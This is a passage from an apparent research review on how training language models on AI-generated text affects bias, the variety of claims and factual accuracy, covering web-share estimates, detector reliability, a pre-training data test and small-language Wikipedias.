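Attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the increase in squared differences under continuation with seeded text. For attorneys, the difference in favour of men grew from 20 to 49 points, as the model classified more of the female attorneys as paralegals, the alternative answer. For nurses, the difference in favour of women grew from 9 to 43 points, and the model classified more of the male nurses as physicians. Among interior designers, however, the difference in favour of women shrank from 30 to 21 points.

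The generated biographies also replaced unusual people with typical ones. One human-written biography describes a dietitian who does not believe in diets, teaches Pilates and has four children. Given the same opening, later models wrote about careers in obesity prevention and weight management, with invented degrees and employers. The opening did not mention the woman's views, so the models filled in details more typical of the profession.

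### Whether bias appears before other damage

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear, and they call this early stage fairness collapse. The first-round results support their conclusion. The gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points in the four synthetic chains, while exam accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points and did not fall under restart with seeded text.

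After that, the order is less clear. Under continuation with seeded text, the gap stayed at about 15 to 16 for the first three rounds while exam accuracy dropped by more than six points. The gap jumped only in the fourth round, so a developer who tested the model on the exam after every round would have noticed a problem before then.

The study also cites an improvement in perplexity from 16.1 to 10.6 in this chain. But the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, about half of which was synthetic, so the drop is weak evidence of the model's quality. Perplexity on unseen human biographies would have been a fairer comparison, and it might have risen from the start.

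The control gives the best evidence that the bias and the falling exam scores have different causes, and this result is stronger than the claim about which damage comes first. By round 4, exam accuracy was 34.6% with human text and 33.8% with seeded text under continuation, so repeated training on biographies explains nearly all of that loss. The bias gap, however, was 12.6 with human text and 20.4 with seeded text, so the synthetic text widened the gap while doing little further harm to exam accuracy.

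With few-shot text under continuation, the gender gap returned almost to its starting point, but the model had not become fairer in any useful sense. Its exam accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing, and its accuracy on the biographies had fallen from 80% to 72%. A model that gives the same answer for nearly everyone in a profession has almost no gender gap there, whether the answer is right or wrong. For attorneys, the gap fell from 44 points in round 2 to 0.2 in round 5.

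Under restart, exam accuracy held up much better, but the gaps still ended at 17.9 and 18.9 points, so the synthetic text alone can pass on the bias. Restart limited the build-up of bias but did not prevent the initial increase. With seeded text, nearly all of the increase came in the first of five rounds. With few-shot text, the gap grew by another 2.5 points after the first round.

Other measures of bias gave mixed results. Under continuation with seeded text, the score on one test of gender stereotypes doubled. On another, which compares pairs of sentences, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57.8% of cases at the start and 55.6% at the end. The gap between how well the model predicted men's and women's biographies grew about as much in the control, so synthetic text probably didn't cause it.

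### Whether a model's own view grows stronger

A view might also spread because each model expresses it more strongly than the last. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits or beliefs, including contempt for humanity and pessimism about Nvidia's shares, then retrained them on their own text. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. Another model scored from 1 to 100 how strongly the answers to 12 questions expressed the trait.

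Under restart, the traits mostly faded or stayed level. Of 270 runs with free-form documents, only 12 showed growth of at least 15 points. Small changes in the data could reverse the outcome. With 24 initial examples, superstitious optimism grew in some chains, but with 26 it almost disappeared by the sixth round. When Roe and colleagues repeated one of the chains that had shown growth ten times with new random seeds, the growth never recurred. With more data, a mystical tone held steady for at least 20 rounds.

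The traits commonly grew when the researchers trained on preferences and continued each round from the previous round's model. Each round trained the model to favor its predecessor's answers over the original model's, which pushed it further from the original. The answers often stayed fairly coherent as the traits grew, though their sentences became much shorter. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

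Such preferences could come from users. Roe and colleagues warn that people may consistently favour agreeable answers, and a similar preference for familiar opinions would work against minority views. But their experiment measured how strongly a model expressed one trait and did not include competing opinions.

Users can also affect the balance of views by leaving. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied loops in which a group that the model serves badly supplies less data for the next round. If a group starts with 10% of the data and its share falls by a fifth each round, it has about 3% after five rounds, even if sampling loses none of its data. In their experiments on three tasks, this feedback increased what they call preference bias and decreased disparate bias. A single bias score could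 therefore improve while another kind of bias grew.

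## Evidence from released models and from the web

Most experiments on self-training loops use small models and little or no outside text. Developers of large commercial models collect much of their training text from the web, where AI writing has been accumulating since late 2022. A comparison of 27 released models found that, in most model families, newer models made a wider variety of claims than older ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the losses seen in the laboratory carried over directly.

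### Counting the claims that models make

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families that appeared between late 2022 and 2025. They chose 155 topics, of which 30 were general, such as nuclear weapons, and 125 concerned people and events from 12 countries. For every model and topic, they measured epistemic diversity, meaning the variety of claims about the world:

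1. They sent the model 200 differently worded requests about the topic, such as a request for an essay. They did this once with the model alone and once with extracts from web pages in the prompt.
2. Llama 3.1 70B split the answers into single claims. In total, 1.7 million answers contained 70 million claims.
3. A smaller model grouped the claims. Two claims belong to the same group if each follows from the other, so a reworded claim does not count as a new one.
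4. They calculated the Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a sample.

With p(i) as the share of claims in group i, the formula is

diversity = exp(−Σ p(i) log p(i))

If a model makes four claims about the Berlin Wall equally often, it scores 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of its statements and the others 10% each, it scores 2.6. A score twice as high corresponds to twice as many equally common claims.

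Comparing equal numbers of claims would favour repetitive models, because a small sample includes nearly all the claims a repetitive model can make but misses many of those a more varied model could make. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each model's range a sample covered, mainly from the share of claims that occurred only once. If a fifth of the claims in a large sample occur once, coverage is about 80%. They then reduced the models' samples to the same coverage.

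Diversity rose from older to newer models in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. The models' average diversity score was about 940 on their own and about 1,600 with web extracts. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, 19% more than the best model, GPT-5, which scored 2,621. Compared with medium-sized models, small models scored about 220 points more and large models about 190 points less.

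The score counts false claims as well as true ones, so a model that invents more details can appear more diverse. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models are less diverse because they memorise more, but small models may also make more mistakes. Grouping errors can also raise the score, because a reworded claim left out of its group counts as a new one. An automated check suggested that the groups missed about 14% of the claims that might have belonged in them. If newer models vary their wording more, part of the rise could come from style.

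### Similar answers from different models

Jiang and colleagues argued in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that different language models give similar answers to open-ended questions. That can be true alongside Wright and colleagues' result, although Wright and colleagues present theirs as a challenge to pessimistic views like this one. Suppose two models each make 1,000 claims about a topic and share none of them. If their successors both make the same 2,000 claims, each model has become twice as diverse, but the total number of different claims is still 2,000.

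The diversity researchers find also depends on how they prompt the models. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, repeated the same request. When they asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. When they asked 100 times for a text about a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. The 6% depends partly on the number of requests, since 100 answers that each name one physicist could cover at most a tenth of a list of 1,000. The concentration on Einstein is clearer evidence of narrowness.

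Kirsten and colleagues define epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model offers, which excludes invented claims. Representing every social group is not enough to meet this definition, because a model can include all groups and still repeat only the best-known part of what each group knows. The definition also requires a standard of validity. This standard is simple to set for a list of Nobel Prize winners, but nobody can list all the valid answers to a question like "Why do people lie?", so researchers would have to sort answers into types and count the types.

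They also distinguish the variety a model produces by default from the variety it can produce when a user asks for alternatives. Stronger prompting recovered some of the missing answers, but a substantial gap remained. The default answers matter more in a self-training loop, because most users don't ask for a second proof and the next model can learn only from text that people publish or collect.

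### Why successive releases are not a self-training loop

The rise in claim diversity does not contradict the laboratory results, because successive releases differ in much more than their share of synthetic text. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. A more than sevenfold increase in training data, as between Llama 2 and Llama 3, can add more claims than synthetic text removes. Developers also change the model size, the data filters, and the later training that turns the model into a chat assistant.

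A model may also train on synthetic text from models other than its predecessor. A new Llama, for example, may train on web pages that ChatGPT wrote, or on rephrased web documents like those Arcee used for Trinity.

For the same reasons, the lack of a rise in Qwen does not show that synthetic text damaged it. Separating the effects would require a controlled comparison, such as between two models that differ only in whether their training text includes AI-written pages. Without one, comparing successive releases can show whether users now get more or less varied claims, but not what synthetic text contributed.

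### How much web text is AI-written

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated how much new web text comes from models. They sampled English websites from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025 and took the earliest saved copy of each page. A commercial detector, Pangram v3, classified the longest paragraph. The share of new websites it marked as AI-generated or AI-assisted reached about 35% by mid-2025.

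The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports a higher figure from the company Graphite. Graphite estimates that AI-generated text reached 36% of articles within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% in the second year, and has stayed near 50% since about January 2025. The table compares these estimates with newer ones from the two studies of the whole web.

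| Source | Pages counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | new English websites | mid-2025 | 35% |
| The Star, citing Graphite | new English articles | early 2025 to early 2026 | about 50% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | all English-only pages | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues | all pages without English | August 2026 | 17.0% |

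The figure from Bestvater and colleagues covers only pages whose code includes a publication date, about 10% to 15% of the sample, and they warn that these pages are not typical of the web. Even if AI produced a constant share of new text, its share of the whole web would rise, because people wrote almost all of the pages published before 2022. A constant share would not explain why Visokay and colleagues found faster growth after January 2025, at 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 before. Graphite counted only articles, so other kinds of pages may account for the difference.

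AI text is much rarer on .edu and .gov sites, which developers may value as training sources, than on .com sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of .com pages contain it, compared with only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. The least-linked 99% of sites hold about 70% of pages and accounted for nearly four fifths of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021.

Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes became about twice as frequent between 2023 and 2026 on web pages published after ChatGPT's launch, while the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. Em dashes also spread in Liu's self-training loop, but the rise on the web could have happened without retraining, because a growing number of pages written by existing chat models would have the same effect.

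### What AI text has done to the web so far

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web was less varied or less accurate in months with more AI text. Using embeddings to measure similarity of meaning, they found that pages became more alike as the AI share grew, with a correlation of 0.47. The average cosine similarity was 0.070 among AI-generated or AI-assisted pages and 0.053 among other pages.

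Dolezal and colleagues describe this as 33% higher similarity. The same figures give scores of 0.465 and 0.474 under the earlier formula for semantic diversity, a difference of only 2%. Both kinds of pages are highly varied because most pairs of websites are unrelated. People may also use AI more for certain subjects, such as marketing, which would make AI pages more alike even if the models' writing on each subject were as varied as people's.

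They found no significant link between the AI share and similarity of style. Their measure compares which sequences of three characters occur in two pages, so it would probably miss most changes in sentence structure.

To check accuracy, GPT-4o-mini extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people searched for evidence for or against them. The share of refuted claims did not rise with the AI share. The correlation was −0.19, which could easily be due to chance. But each person checked claims from only five pages, so there were at most 1,250 judgments, or fewer than 40 per month. If 5% of claims were false, a typical month would contain about two false ones, and the error rate would vary by several percentage points by chance. With so few months, only a correlation stronger than about 0.34 would be significant. The result is evidence against a large fall in accuracy, but a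 gradual one could have gone undetected.

### How reliably detectors recognise AI text

All these estimates of the AI share depend on detectors. Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms by running their main detector, the open version of Pangram, on pages from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text. They had set it to flag 1% of human texts in standard tests, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Many false alarms came from the same sites, which suggests that the detector sometimes reacts to page templates.

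The detector also misses AI text. In one large English test, it recognised 72% of AI-generated texts. A simple correction for both kinds of error is

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the detector flags 20% of pages, with a false alarm rate of 4.5% and a detection rate of 72%, the true share is about 23%. Visokay and colleagues applied the same principle in a more detailed model, which lets the error rates vary with the site, the length of the text and other properties.

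Outside English, the detector caught only 36% of AI text in a test that used models from around 2023. More than half of the non-English pages in the study are in languages for which the researchers had no test texts. The estimate of 17% includes a correction for missed pages, so it is too high if the detector actually catches more than 36% of the AI text on these pages.

Commercial detectors appear to do better. A newer version, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and detected 71% of the non-English AI texts. Dolezal and colleagues report that Pangram v3 made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words, but they tested only 20 AI-generated and 20 human texts in each length range. The open and commercial versions can also disagree on real web pages. Bestvater and colleagues found that they classified 96% of pages the same way, but when nine pages in ten are human-written,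 two detectors agree on most pages even if they often differ about which ones contain AI text. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for this, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

### Testing a collection before training on it

A developer may care less about single pages than about whether a whole collection is safe to train on. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, a paper from September 2026, propose a test for this that needs no access to the models that wrote the text. It combines three measurements: the variety of words, how quickly the frequency of short phrases falls off among the rare ones, and how much three small language models differ in their ability to predict the text. AI text tends to be about equally predictable for all three. The score is the distance between these measurements, f, and their average in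 clean human text, μ:

score = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

The matrix Σ records how much the measurements normally vary and how much they vary together, so a difference that is common among human texts adds little to the score.

The test often distinguished AI text from human text. When the researchers excluded related models from the three predictors, a random AI-generated document scored higher than a random clean one in 82% to 96% of comparisons, depending on the model that wrote it. Each comparison used only 12 documents of each kind, and results varied considerably between repeated runs. On hand-written repetitive text, word variety alone ranked collections by synthetic share slightly better than the combined score did.

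Myakala and colleagues also tried removing the most suspicious documents before training. They added eight invented facts to a small collection, 70% of which was synthetic, and fine-tuned a small model on it. When the synthetic text came from a language model, the fine-tuned model recalled seven of the eight facts before any removal. Recall stayed at seven until the researchers had removed 60% of the collection, then fell to five at 75%, because they were now deleting documents that contained the facts. The synthetic text had done no measurable harm, so the experiment couldn't show whether removing it helps.

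None of the test texts came from a model trained on another model's output. The score may therefore detect AI text in general without measuring how many generations of retraining came before it.

### Wikipedias in languages with few speakers

Loss of variety and factual errors could combine most easily in languages with little human-written text online. Wikipedia is an important source of text for some of these languages. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, published in 2025, reports that machine translations have swamped many of the smaller editions. Volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. In Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, the magazine's audit found machine-translated passages in more than two thirds of pages longer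 than several sentences.

Translation can change facts as well as language. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* reports that AI translations swapped sources, added unsourced sentences, or cited unrelated material for whole paragraphs. Wikipedia editors introduced new rules and restricted some of the contributors paid to translate articles with AI.

Careful proofreading can prevent much of this. The National Library of Wales's *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* describes Welsh summaries that a GPT model wrote and a person proofread. The proofreader found very few factual mistakes and no invented information. Most corrections concerned the language, which was often too literal. For example, the model regularly translated "silent films" as "Ffilmau tawel", which means "quiet films". Some mistakes followed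 the same pattern in every article, so the proofreader could correct them all at once.

If no one proofreads the translations, a shared error like this can become more common than the correct term. Suppose 20 human-written pages in a small language use the established term for silent films, and 60 machine-translated pages use an incorrect literal translation. A model that learns these proportions will use the wrong term three times out of four, and even more often at a low temperature. In English, thousands of human-written pages would outweigh the same 60 pages.

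Translated articles may also replace local knowledge with the English version of a subject. Wright and colleagues compared models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more, and for none did they reflect the local articles more. The researchers asked the questions in English, which probably contributed to this result. If editors filled the local edition with translations from English, both editions would make the same claims, so this gap would shrink even though the local account had disappeared.

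Developers would find it hard to filter out the translated pages, since detectors perform poorly in many languages. Translation software trained on those pages could repeat their mistakes in the next batch of articles. The reports document how much machine-translated text these editions contain, but no experiment has yet measured how training on it affects models.

### Whether severe collapse is realistic

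Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions of model collapse depend on conditions that developers do not reproduce. They say realistic experiments should let computing power, training data and data quality increase, and let synthetic text accumulate alongside human text, with the share of human text falling over time. Under these conditions, they do not expect prediction error on human text to rise catastrophically or without limit.

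They also calculate how slowly total collapse would arrive under simple repeated sampling and refitting. The expected number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to

D × H

where D is the number of samples per generation and H is the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. For N equally common outcomes, H is log N. With 1,000 samples and 50 such outcomes, the product is about 3,900. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an estimate of a quadrillion tokens of available text, and conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

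However, rare facts disappear long before total collapse, the last stage of this process. As the calculation for small samples showed, a fact with two expected mentions has about a 13.5% chance of being absent from the next training set. That chance is practically the same whether the collection has a million documents or a trillion. A larger collection helps only if it also contains more mentions of the fact.

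Schaeffer and colleagues accept this point. They predict that some rare content will be lost, say that nobody knows how much or how quickly, and warn that the loss may affect marginalised groups most. They are therefore arguing mainly against the idea that synthetic text will make future models useless, and they do not rule out slower damage.

Such damage could escape notice. Myakala and colleagues warn that a model can keep writing fluently after its factual accuracy has begun to fall, so reading its output won't reveal the problem. Standard tests may not reveal it either. If a 1,000-question test has ten questions about rare facts and a new model can no longer answer five of them, its score falls by half a percentage point, which is less than the standard error of about 1.1 points at a score of 85%. If more training data also corrects the model's answers to 30 other questions, its score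 rises by 2.5 points overall despite the loss.

This argument explains how losses could stay hidden, but it is not evidence that they are occurring in released models. Myakala and colleagues rely on research on knowledge collapse for their claim that fluency outlasts accuracy. In that research, the experiment by Keisha and colleagues had no control chain trained on human text. Myakala and colleagues' own fine-tuning test found no loss of facts from synthetic text.

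A better test would ask each new model the same questions that Calderon and colleagues asked about the least-visited and most-visited Wikipedia pages. This would show whether accuracy on rare facts is falling relative to accuracy on common ones. A comparison model trained without AI-written pages would help show whether synthetic text is the cause.
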